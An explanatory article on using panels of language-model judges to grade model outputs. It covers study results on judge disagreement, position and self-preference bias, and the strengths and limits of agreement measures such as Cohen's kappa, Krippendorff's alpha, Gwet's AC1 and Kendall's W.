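# Panels of language-model judges: disagreement, cost and what agreement shows

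## How a multi-judge evaluation works

An evaluation of a language model consists of a set of prompts and a way to grade the model's answers. In many evaluations the grader is also a language model, usually called a *judge*. Each *item* the judge grades may be a prompt with one answer or a prompt with two answers to compare. For each item, the judge returns a *verdict*, which is a label, a score or a preference. A *panel* is a group of judges, or several runs of one judge, that grade the same items.

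### Why models grade models

Many outputs can be checked without a judge. A test suite can run a program that a model has written, and a script can compare a number it has computed with the correct one. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers by Claude's developer, Anthropic, recommends using such code wherever it is sufficient, because it is fast, cheap and reproducible. But it is also brittle, and one benchmark's grader marked 96.12 wrong because the reference answer was 96.124991….

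Summaries, advice and essays are harder to grade because many different texts would be good answers. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE compare an output's words with those of a human-written reference, so a correct answer that is worded differently gets a poor mark. People can grade such texts, but human grading is slow and expensive.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 in place of human graders and called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans matched each other. The practice then spread faster than efforts to validate it. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) cite an analysis of language-processing papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies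 with a model judge had explicitly validated it against humans. Panels are attractive partly because a second judge is much easier to get than a set of human labels.

### What a verdict looks like

To give the simplest kind of verdict, a judge reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, say from 1 to 10, or a label such as "toxic". Zheng and colleagues argued that a single score may miss small differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to drift when the judge model changes.

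In a pairwise choice, the judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. This suits close comparisons, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Arena-Hard, a widely used set of 500 user prompts, avoids this growth by comparing every model with one fixed baseline model.

A judge can also score an answer against a reference, which is a correct solution included in the prompt. References matter most where the judge might get the problem wrong. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing it two answers to each in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. The answers shown misled GPT-4 even on at least one problem it could solve when asked separately.

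A rubric breaks quality into separate criteria. In *Polistemics* (2026), a test of language models as sources of political and election information, each judge answers yes or no to every question in the rubric, and the score is the share of passes. *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of legal work at the level of a magistrate, gives its judges an official rubric with the expected elements and their points, but asks for only one score from 0 to 10 and a short justification. If two judges give a response 6 and 8, the scores don't show which element they graded differently. Anthropic suggests going further than *Polistemics* by using a separate judge for each dimension.

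### One run, step by step

The evaluators first run every model under test on the prompts and store the answers, so that all judges grade identical text. This was essential in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), a study of how often judges change their verdicts, because with the answers fixed, any change between runs had to come from the judge.

Evaluators next hide which model wrote each response. The judges in *Magis-Bench* receive the question, the rubric and the response, but nothing that identifies the model that wrote it. Even a neutral label can bias a judge, since Claude-v1, an early judge, tended to favour whichever answer the prompt called "Assistant A". With names hidden, a judge may still favour text whose style resembles its own, so the panel in *Polistemics* consists of three models from families other than the ones under evaluation.

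Every judge then gets every item in a separate call, with the same instructions, and doesn't see the other judges' verdicts. Pairwise items need an extra precaution because many judges favour the first or the second position. Zheng and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. The effect of order varies by judge. According to *Reliability without Validity* (2026), swapping the order changed 2.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts on the JudgeBench benchmark and 38.0% of GPT-4o-mini's.

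A judge model replies in text, and a program has to extract the verdict from it. *RoPoLL* (2026) defines a judge as a model, a rubric and a parser together. The parser can considerably affect the results. In a pilot run by Ayyagari, about 24% of the replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro yielded no verdict because they reached the length limit before giving one. Ayyagari traced most of these failures to runaway repetition caused by the pilot's very small reasoning budget. Requiring a fixed format, with one field for the explanation and one for the verdict, brought the failures close to zero. The full study had a rule to stop if more than 1% of a run's replies failed to parse.

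Evaluators can retry the remaining failures. If an item still has no verdict, a blank is the accurate record. *RoPoLL* describes pipelines that instead convert a refusal or malformed reply into a fixed score such as zero, which makes the failure indistinguishable from the lowest possible grade. Anthropic recommends giving judges an "Unknown" option for when they lack the information to decide, and this answer needs its own code so that it isn't confused with a grade.

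The result is a table with one row for each item and one column for each judge. Here is an invented example with three judges and five answers to factual questions:

| Item | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Majority | Reference label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | correct | incorrect | correct | correct | incorrect |
| 3 | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
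| 4 | correct | (no valid reply) | incorrect | none | correct |
| 5 | correct | correct | correct | correct | incorrect |

Every statistic about a panel comes from a table like this. Each column shows how strict a judge is. A passed four of the five answers, and C passed three. Comparing two columns shows how often those judges agree. A and C match on four of the five answers, and A and B match on three of the four that both graded. Each row gives the panel's result, decided here by majority vote. When judges give scores, panels often use the mean instead.

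The last column holds *reference labels*, the answers evaluators check a judge against. These usually come from humans or from a test that a computer can run. Many evaluations have no reference labels. Without them, item 5, where all three judges agree but are wrong, looks the same as item 1.

The evaluators then report the combined result, ideally with each judge's scores beside it. *Magis-Bench* reports the scores from each of its four judges along with their mean.

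### Three things called a panel

The columns of the table may be different models, repeated runs of one model, or one model given different prompts. People call all of these panels, but a panel can only reveal the kinds of variation it includes.

Using different models as judges reveals differences in judgment that come from training. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models grade 600 answers to very hard questions, with the correct answer supplied, under three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each combination counted as one judge, and the 60 judges were 96.5% accurate on average. When two judges differed only in the underlying model, they gave different verdicts on 4.1% of all items, but on 36.5% of the 47 items that the study classed as ambiguous.

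The two judges also made opposite kinds of errors. On a middle group of 124 items, where nearly all of the 60 judges agreed, GPT-5.5 erred only by failing correct answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash only by passing wrong ones. These results call for caution because the answers came from another Gemini model and because, for most items, the study took its reference labels from the judges' own consensus. An "error" in the middle group therefore means a departure from the other judges.

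Running the same model repeatedly shows how much its verdicts vary at random. Some variation remains even at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next word and so should give the same verdict each time. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs at temperature zero and measured the flip rate, the share of pairs of runs that gave different verdicts on the same item. On Arena-Hard, the flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

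At temperature 1, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found mean flip rates near 14% for both of its judges over 29 questions, but the rate varied widely by question. Many questions had a rate of zero, while GPT-4.1-mini reached 56% on one reasoning question. A single disagreement between two models may therefore be noise, and checking whether it is requires repeated runs.

Averaging a judge's scores over several runs reduces noise. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) draws eight scores for each response from one model and takes the mean to estimate the model's average score. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the runs share, such as a tendency to score long answers higher.

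A judge can give consistent results across runs and still disagree with other judges. In Ayyagari's data, 12 of 15 expected orderings between pairs of models (a vendor's larger model above its smaller one, for instance) held in every run of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 8 held for every judge that graded them. A consistent judge can also be sensitive to the order of the answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same repeat-run agreement on JudgeBench (0.979 and 0.978, where 1 is perfect), but swapping the order of the answers changed 36.7% of Qwen's verdicts and 2.0% of Gemini's.

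Running one model under different prompts shows which verdicts depend on the wording of the instructions. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff changed only the amount of detail in the prompt, 2.5% of all verdicts switched, as did 17.5% of verdicts on ambiguous items. Some of this switching was probably run-to-run noise, but the prompt also affected which kind of error the judges made. The share of errors that were wrong answers accepted as correct fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, and it fell for nine of the ten models.

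The same study compared these arrangements on a different task, rating the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, with human ratings as the reference. Groups of three different models with the same prompt and scale had 27.9% less average bias than a single judge on sentiment and 18.6% less on toxicity. Using one model with three different prompts reduced bias less. Varying the model, prompt and scale together reduced it most, by 37.0% on sentiment and 34.6% on toxicity. The models are therefore the first thing to vary in a panel meant to cancel out bias.

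### The original panel of small models

The usual form of the method comes from *Replacing Judges with Juries*, by Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), though others had already tried several large models as judges of paired answers. The group, at the AI company Cohere, proposed replacing one large judge with several small ones from different *model families*, which are groups of models from one developer that share training methods or data. Its panel consisted of Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The group compared this panel with GPT-4, then the default judge, which cost several times as much to run as all three together.

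The study covered six datasets. Five contained factual questions with reference answers. For these, each judge labelled a model's answer correct or incorrect, and the panel took a vote. The sixth was Arena-Hard, where the judges compared answers in pairs and the panel averaged their scores. For the factual questions, human annotators decided whether the model's answer contained the reference answer. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the humans on three of the factual datasets, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two graders always agree.

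| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| String match (no model) | 0.651 | 0.827 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three. On Arena-Hard, its ranking of models was also closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings) was 0.778 for the panel and 0.667 for GPT-4. The study lists scores for nine models, so the panel put about four pairs of models in the wrong order and GPT-4 about six, a difference too small to be strong evidence.

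The case against GPT-4 is weaker than it looks from the table. On Natural Questions, a plain string match agreed with the humans more often than GPT-4 did, which is a reason to suspect the set-up. Verga and colleagues suspected it too and tried other prompts. GPT-4 scored 0.518 with no examples in the prompt, and 0.725, on a par with GPT-3.5, with examples and an instruction not to overthink the task. Changing the prompt therefore moved GPT-4's score by 0.207, which is more than the panel's 0.136 lead over it in the table.

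The panel's 0.763 is still higher than GPT-4's best score. But the panel got it with the standard prompt, under which the judges had agreed best with humans on average. Under the prompt that worked best for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 fell to 0.509 and the panel to 0.699, below GPT-4.

The panel did not always beat its own members either. Haiku alone did better on HotpotQA. On the two remaining question sets, which require several searches for each answer, Haiku beat the panel on one (0.898 to 0.896) and Command R beat it on the other (0.886 to 0.871). A single small model therefore matched or beat the panel on three of the five sets, but it was not the same model each time, and nobody could have known which one to choose without the human labels.

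The better argument for the panel may be that its errors vary less from one model to another. On one question set, the difference between the accuracy it assigned to models and the human figure had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. Individual judges also tended to score their own output most generously. A later paper, *Who judges the judges?* (2026), objects that pooling everything into one score hides disagreements between the judges and leaves no verdicts on separate criteria.

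### A panel from 2026

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether language models refuse to help with research misconduct, such as inventing data or faking a peer review. It has 270 scenarios, each written in five versions. Four ask for the misconduct with varying openness, and one is a legitimate request. Sixteen models answered all 1,350 prompts, producing 21,600 responses.

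Two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, graded every response. Their instructions gave them the role of a research integrity officer and listed ten areas of research conduct. Each judge had to label the response "compliance" or "refusal", then score the quality of any refusal from 1 to 3. Responses to legitimate requests had a separate pair of labels. The judges had to reply in JSON, a structured text format that a program can read, and give their reasoning before the final values.

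Most models had a limit of 400 tokens, or word fragments, and Google's Gemini models used so much of that limit on internal reasoning that some answers were cut off. To work around this, the team had the Gemini models start with a line saying whether they would do as asked. It told the judges to rely on that line if there was little else to read, so in those cases they graded a stated intention rather than an answer.

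GPT-5.5 returned a valid verdict for 21,492 responses (99.50%) and Claude Opus 4.7 for 20,621 (95.47%). Opus failed to return a valid verdict more often for responses to the most covert requests (304 of 4,320) than for responses to the overt ones (123), so any comparison of the two judges covers slightly fewer of the cases that are hardest to recognise as misconduct. Both judges returned valid verdicts for 20,548 responses, and they gave the same decision on 96.3% of these, with a kappa of 0.942.

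Meguimtsop and colleagues took their published refusal rates from GPT-5.5 alone, because it had more valid replies, and used Opus to check it rather than combining the verdicts. As another check, three people labelled a sample of 1,000 responses. GPT-5.5 matched the majority label on 90.8% of the usable sample, and Opus matched it on 91.5%.

The judges were weakest on one of the four misconduct versions, in which the user puts a questionable aim into ordinary research language. They agreed with each other on 92.4% of responses to these prompts, but in the human sample GPT-5.5 matched the majority on only 77.7% and Opus on 76.6%. All three people agreed on only 77.2%, so the human majority is itself an uncertain standard here. Even so, the two judges agreed with each other far more often than either agreed with the people, and the judges' results alone would not have shown this.

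## How agreement between judges is measured

*Agreement coefficients* measure how closely judges' verdicts match. *Raw agreement* is the percentage of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Kappa also adjusts for the matches that two unrelated judges would produce by chance. The two judges in SciIntBench had a raw agreement of 96.3% and a kappa of 0.942, but the gap can be much larger elsewhere, with a raw agreement of 90% and a kappa of 0.44.

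### Correcting for chance

Two judges that pass nearly every output will agree most of the time, even if their verdicts have nothing to do with the text. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this in 1960:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is raw agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected from two unrelated judges that use each label as often as the real ones do. Pₑ equals the sum, over all labels, of the share of items one judge gives that label multiplied by the share the other judge gives it. Kappa is 1 when the judges always match, 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they match less often.

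Suppose two judges grade 100 outputs. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and they disagree on 10, of which each judge passes 5. Each judge therefore passes 90% of the outputs. Two judges grading independently at that rate would both pass 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is 0.82. Raw agreement is 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

Now suppose the judges still split on 10 outputs but pass 45 together and fail 45 together. Raw agreement is still 0.90, but each judge passes half the outputs, so Pₑ falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.80.

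Counting disagreements makes the reason easier to see. Kappa equals 1 minus the ratio of actual to expected disagreements. In the set with mostly passes, unrelated judges would disagree on 18 outputs, and the actual judges disagree on 10. In the balanced set, unrelated judges would disagree on 50, so 10 is a much better result.

### Larger panels, blanks and scores

Cohen's kappa compares two judges, while Fleiss' kappa, introduced in 1971, works for a panel of any size. In Fleiss' kappa, the observed agreement, Pₒ, is the share of pairs of judges that give the same verdict on an item, averaged over all items. A 2–1 vote among three judges counts as one third because one of the three pairs matches. The agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is the sum of the squared shares of each label among all the judges' verdicts. Fleiss' kappa is a single number for the whole panel, so evaluators also need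 the kappa for each pair to find out whether one judge differs from the rest.

In its usual form, Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of verdicts for every item. Krippendorff's alpha doesn't, which makes it useful when some replies fail to parse. Its formula is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. Take the three invented judges of five factual answers from the previous section, where Judge B gave no valid reply on item 4 and the other two disagreed. Alpha is 0.66 on the four complete items and 0.42 on all five. Dropping the incomplete item would remove one of only two items on which the panel disagreed.

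Alpha also works for ordered grades and numerical scores, because the evaluators choose how much each disagreement counts. For scores, the usual choice is the squared difference, so a 6 against an 8 counts four times as much as a 6 against a 7. A weighted version of kappa similarly gives partial credit for scores or grades that are close.

For two judges and plain labels, alpha and kappa are usually almost equal. In the example with mostly passes, alpha is 0.45 and kappa is 0.44, a small difference due to alpha's correction for sample size. The gap grows when one judge uses a label more often than the other, because alpha pools their label rates while kappa keeps them separate. *Reliability without Validity* gives both coefficients for 21 judges, each compared with reference labels. On the JudgeBench benchmark, the two coefficients differ by at most 0.006 for every judge except Qwen 3 8B,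 which has a kappa of 0.289 and an alpha of 0.257. The larger gap fits Qwen's strong preference for one answer position, which would skew its label rates.

For numerical scores, many studies use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences between items:

ICC = σ²(items) / (σ²(items) + σ²(error))

Evaluators have to decide whether a difference in strictness between judges counts as error. If one judge gives three answers 4, 6 and 8 and another gives them 6, 8 and 10, the scores are perfectly correlated. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for consistency is 1 because it ignores the constant difference, while the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.67 because it counts it. If a paper reports "the ICC" without specifying the version, readers can't tell whether a high value means that the judges gave similar scores or that their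 scores differed by a roughly constant amount.

Kendall's W is for rankings. Add up the ranks that each of n models receives from m judges, and let S be the sum of the squared deviations of these totals from their mean. Then

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Kendall's W is 1 when all the rankings are identical. With m judges, unrelated rankings give an average W of 1/m rather than 0, so the baseline for four judges is 0.25.

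Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently, which the next part covers. The table shows what each coefficient is suited to.

| Coefficient | Kind of verdict | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Labels, preferences | Two, or an average over pairs |
| Cohen's kappa | Labels, preferences | Two |
| Fleiss' kappa | Labels, preferences | Two or more, no blanks |
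| Krippendorff's alpha | Labels, ordered grades, scores | Two or more, blanks allowed |
| Gwet's AC1 | Labels, preferences | Two or more |
| Intraclass correlation | Scores | Two or more |
| Kendall's W | Rankings | Two or more |

Researchers roughly follow this division in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that researchers commonly used Cohen's kappa or the ICC for categories and ordered grades, and ordinary correlations for continuous scores. Correlations, like the ICC for consistency, don't reflect whether one judge grades more strictly than another.

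### The dispute over low kappas

Medical researchers criticized kappa long before language models were used as judges. *High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) describes two paradoxes. One is the case above, in which raw agreement is high but kappa is low because one label is much more common than the other.

The other paradox is that kappa can rise when judges differ more in strictness. Suppose that one judge had passed all 10 of the disputed outputs in the example. It would have passed 95 outputs in total and the other judge 85. Raw agreement would still be 0.90, but kappa would rise from 0.44 to 0.46. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves the general result that, at a fixed level of raw agreement, kappa is lower for judges with similar label rates.

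In an example from Gwet (2008), *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, two raters classify 125 people. Both rate 118 of them positive, and they disagree about the other seven. Raw agreement is 0.944, but Fleiss' kappa is −0.03, nominally worse than chance. Gwet took such results as evidence that kappa misestimates chance agreement.

Gwet's theoretical argument uses two raters who recognise positive and negative cases equally well and make independent errors. Their raw agreement doesn't depend on how common positive cases are, but their kappa does. Two such judges that are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of outputs in any set. Their kappa is 0.81 if half the outputs are good, 0.45 if 95% are good, and 0.14 if 99% are good. The judges are equally accurate in all three sets, so it seems odd for a measure of their reliability to fall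 so far.

AC1 is Gwet's remedy. It assumes that a rater either knows the right label or flips a fair coin, and it treats agreement as chance only if at least one rater flipped. A coin flip matches the other verdict half the time, so chance agreement is half the probability that somebody flipped. Nobody can observe the flips, so Gwet estimated that probability from the balance of the labels, as 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of passes. It equals 1 when passes and fails are equally common, and it approaches 0 when nearly everything passes. Halving it gives

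Pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

which goes into the same formula as before. In the example with mostly passes, Pₑ is 0.18 and AC1 is 0.88. On Gwet's table of 125 people, AC1 is 0.94. With balanced labels, AC1 and kappa are both 0.80.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that the low kappa is correct. If two raters each give 90% positive ratings, the lowest agreement they can have is 80%, at which kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. They also point out that 2π(1 − π) is the probability that two unrelated raters with the same label rates will *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. For the same observed agreement, it rises as the labels become less balanced, even though chance agreement becomes more likely.

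Gwet's own model can be used to show a serious defect in AC1, which is supposed to correct for chance agreement but can score random judges higher than accurate ones. Suppose 95% of the outputs are good. Two judges that are each 95% accurate agree on 90.5% of items, and so do two judges that ignore the outputs and pass 95% of them at random. Kappa is 0.45 for the accurate pair and 0 for the random pair, while AC1 is 0.89 for the accurate pair and 0.90 for the random pair. Gwet did show that AC1 is less biased than kappa in his model, but Vach and Gerke object that he measured the bias against a "true" value that the model itself defines.

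A third position is that kappa is a valid measure but researchers often use it for the wrong purpose. In *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (2013), de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues describe raw agreement as an absolute measure and kappa as a relative one. They give the example of a weighing scale that is typically off by half a kilogram. The error is the same whoever is on the scale, but it matters little for telling adults apart and a great deal for telling newborn babies apart. Kappa likewise measures the judges' disagreements relative to the variety in the sample. If almost all the outputs are good, there is little variety, so even a few disagreements lower kappa a lot.

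For a doctor who wants to know whether a colleague would make the same diagnosis, de Vet and colleagues recommend *specific agreement*, calculated separately for each label. If a is the number of joint passes, d the number of joint fails and s the number of splits, then

agreement on passes = 2a / (2a + s)

agreement on fails = 2d / (2d + s)

The table gives all these figures for the two sets of 100 outputs.

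| | Mostly passes | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Joint passes / joint fails / splits | 85 / 5 / 10 | 45 / 45 / 10 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Agreement on passes | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Agreement on fails | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The last row explains the low kappa better than any argument about chance. In the set with mostly passes, when one judge fails an output, the other fails it only half the time. That is a real weakness if the evaluation is meant to find bad outputs, and the 0.90 agreement rate doesn't show it. But 0.90 is the right number for estimating how often a second judge would return the same verdict on outputs like these. A lower kappa on one dataset also doesn't show that the judges are worse on it. In Gwet's example, kappa falls from 0.81 to 0.14 because the data change, while the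 judges remain equally accurate.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026), a study of language-model judges, had two people check 200 pairs of answers that were meant to be equivalent in substance. Their raw agreement was 92%. The study reports an AC1 of 0.918 instead of kappa, on the ground that kappa falls sharply when one label dominates. Both people called 183 pairs equivalent and one pair not equivalent, and they disagreed on the other 16. If they had two labels to choose from, these counts imply a kappa of about 0.1 at most and an agreement of 0.11 on the "not equivalent" label. The study needed to know that the pairs were equivalent, and the 183 joint verdicts support that, but the data offer almost no evidence that the two people could recognise a pair that was not equivalent.

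### Where "substantial agreement" comes from

Papers often describe a kappa in words, such as "substantial" for 0.65. The words come from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977), which labels a kappa "poor" below 0, "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80, and "almost perfect" above 0.80.

Landis and Koch called these limits "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example. In that example, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted patients into four classes by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. They agreed on 64 of the 149 patients from Winnipeg, which gives a kappa of 0.208, on the border between "slight" and "fair".

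*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* lists the Landis and Koch labels alongside a version by the statistician Douglas Altman, in which a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 is "good" and one up to 0.20 is "poor". Neither set of labels accounts for class balance or the consequences of a wrong verdict.

The labels cause more trouble when people apply them to other coefficients. In the example with mostly passes, the agreement is "moderate" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of real psychiatric diagnoses that favours AC1, gives one pair of raters a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial") for the same diagnoses. Vach and Gerke say nobody should apply the labels to AC1, since its values are usually higher than kappa's, often much higher.

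### Twenty-one judges against reference labels

*Reliability without Validity*, by Norman, Rivera and Hughes, is the largest comparison of raw agreement and kappa for language-model judges. It covers 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 verdicts, collected over five weeks in March and April 2026. The judges ran at temperature zero, with reasoning switched off or minimized where the provider allowed it. The study compares each judge with reference labels rather than with the other judges, but the coefficients work the same way.

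Each item was a pair of answers from one of three benchmarks. MT-Bench has expert human preferences, including ties. JudgeBench has labels for objective correctness in areas such as mathematics and coding. RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. The gap in the table is raw agreement minus kappa, in percentage points, averaged over the 21 judges.

| Benchmark | Items | Mean gap | Lowest and highest kappa |
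|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | 38.6 | 0.376 and 0.511 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 23.7 | 0.271 and 0.875 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | 10.2 | 0.616 and 0.898 |

The paper's appendix prints 24.0 and 10.4 for the last two gaps, but 23.7 and 10.2 match its results for the individual judges.

Norman and colleagues call the gap "kappa deflation" and conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges can tell good answers from bad. The two smaller gaps mostly reflect how often the judges were wrong. With two equally common labels, kappa is 2Pₒ − 1, so the gap is 1 − Pₒ, which is the judge's error rate. Mean raw agreement was 0.79 on JudgeBench and 0.91 on RewardBench, so we should expect gaps of about 21 and 9 points. The actual gaps are a little larger.

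The MT-Bench gap is harder to explain by chance agreement alone. The paper assumes three balanced labels, so chance agreement is about one third, and it reports that 85% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. But with that level of chance agreement, the formula gives 0.775. The likely reason for the difference is that raw agreement excludes the items that humans called ties, while kappa appears to include them. Part of the 38.6 points therefore probably reflects how poorly the judges match humans on ties. The recommendation to report a chance-corrected coefficient still stands, but it and raw agreement should be calculated on the same items.

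RewardBench was also an extreme case of class imbalance. Its standard loading program always puts the chosen answer in position A, so the reference label is always A. A judge's raw agreement is then the share of items on which it picks A, and the expected agreement is the same number, so kappa is zero for every judge. Norman and colleagues had predicted that kappa would stay below 0.05 on this benchmark. After they randomised the positions, it ranged from 0.616 to 0.898. A set with only one reference label cannot show whether a judge can tell two labels apart, so the original zeros were not evidence that the judges were useless.

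The judges' ranking also changed with the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four throughout. Some of the movement is probably noise, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench are less than 0.01 apart on average, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The benchmarks also measure different things, and a judge that matches human preferences may be poor at spotting mathematical errors.

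### Agreement on items and agreement on rankings

Many evaluations rank models by their average scores over many items. Two judges can agree closely on these averages while hardly agreeing on individual items.

Suppose that each verdict is the model's true quality plus random noise, and that the noise is independent from item to item and from judge to judge. Let true quality have a variance of 0.01 across models. This means a standard deviation of 0.1, or 10 percentage points if quality is a pass rate. Let the noise in one verdict have a variance of 0.25, about what a pass/fail verdict has when both outcomes are equally likely. The correlation between two judges is the variance they share divided by the total variance. On single items, this is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.25), or 0.04. Averaging over n items divides the noise variance by n and leaves the true differences alone:

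correlation = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.25/n)

| Items averaged | Correlation between two judges |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.95 |

The judges are the same in every row, so one team could report 0.95 and another 0.04 for the same pair. The result depends on the judges' noise being independent. If both judges favour long answers, averaging makes them agree more closely on a ranking that partly reflects length.

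*Magis-Bench* reports very high agreement between judges on a ranking. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 graded 23 models' answers to 74 questions from eight examinations for judicial posts in Brazil. Sixteen of the questions require a complete civil or criminal judgment. Each judge's average scores gave a ranking of the models, and the four rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.984. Kendall's tau between pairs of judges ranged from 0.897 to 0.945, which means that any two judges disagreed about the order of only 7 to 13 of the 253 pairs of models. Removing any one judge moved no model by more than two places.

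*Magis-Bench* does not report how closely judges agree on single answers, and W gives little indication of it. The models' average scores have a variance of about 2.2. If each judge's score for an answer contained a large independent error, with a standard deviation of 2 points on the 10-point scale, two judges' scores would correlate at about 0.36 across the models' answers to a single question. Their averages over the 74 questions would still correlate at about 0.98. The real judges may be much more consistent, but the published W would be about the same either way.

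W also does not measure whether the judges gave similar scores. Gemini 3 Pro gave the 23 models an average of 4.76, and GPT-5.1 gave them 4.04. Gemini scored 19 of the models higher than any of the other three judges did. A threshold such as "at least 6 out of 10" would therefore pass more models with one judge than with the other, although their rankings are nearly identical. The difference was smaller on a set of answers that GPT-5.2 wrote after it was given the official rubric. Every judge gave those answers an average of at least 9.87.

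W also depends on which models are being ranked, much as kappa depends on the class balance. Average scores in *Magis-Bench* run from 1.82 for Qwen3-8B to 6.97 for Gemini 3 Pro, and even a careless judge can put those two in the right order. The eight models in places 10 to 17 are within about half a point of one another, and the published scores for these eight alone give a W of about 0.66. This is still well above the chance level of 0.25, but the panel is much less help in choosing among these eight than one would expect from a W of 0.984.

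Two judges can also agree on nearly every item and still rank the models differently. When several models are almost equally good, a few disputed items are enough to change their order.

The kind of agreement that matters depends on how the verdicts will be used. A team choosing a model needs the judges to agree on the ranking, especially among the leading candidates. Agreement on single items matters when the verdicts are used to filter training data, block unsafe replies or decide which answers a human should check, and a high Kendall's W for the ranking is not evidence that the judges agree on single items.

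### What to report

Evaluators who report an agreement coefficient should say whether it measures agreement on single verdicts, average scores or a ranking. They should also give the number of items and models, the version of the coefficient, and how they treated ties and missing verdicts. MT-Bench shows that different rules for ties can make two figures impossible to compare.

Every agreement figure for labels should be reported with the class balance. With two labels, the simplest way is to print the four counts (both pass, both fail, and each kind of split), from which a reader can calculate raw agreement, kappa, AC1 and specific agreement. With more labels, a rare one may have little effect on the overall figure, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* advises calculating and checking the kappa of each category. None of these coefficients can distinguish shared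 correct verdicts from shared mistakes. That requires reference labels and a measure such as the phi coefficient between the judges' errors.

Class balance also affects how precisely kappa can be estimated. If the 100 outputs in the worked example are independent, the standard formula gives an approximate 95% interval for kappa of 0.16 to 0.73 in the set with mostly passes, and 0.68 to 0.92 in the balanced set. The first interval is wide because only about ten outputs show how the judges handle failures. Adding more outputs that are likely to fail would narrow the interval, but it would also change the class balance and therefore kappa, so the evaluators would have to report it.

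These intervals are too narrow if the items are not independent, and items in model evaluations seldom are. SciIntBench, for instance, has 80 responses to each of its 270 scenarios, and judges who disagree on one response to a scenario may disagree on many of the others. If disagreements within a scenario had a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the agreement rate would be 1 + 79 × 0.1 = 8.9 times what the usual formula gives, and the interval would be about three times as wide.

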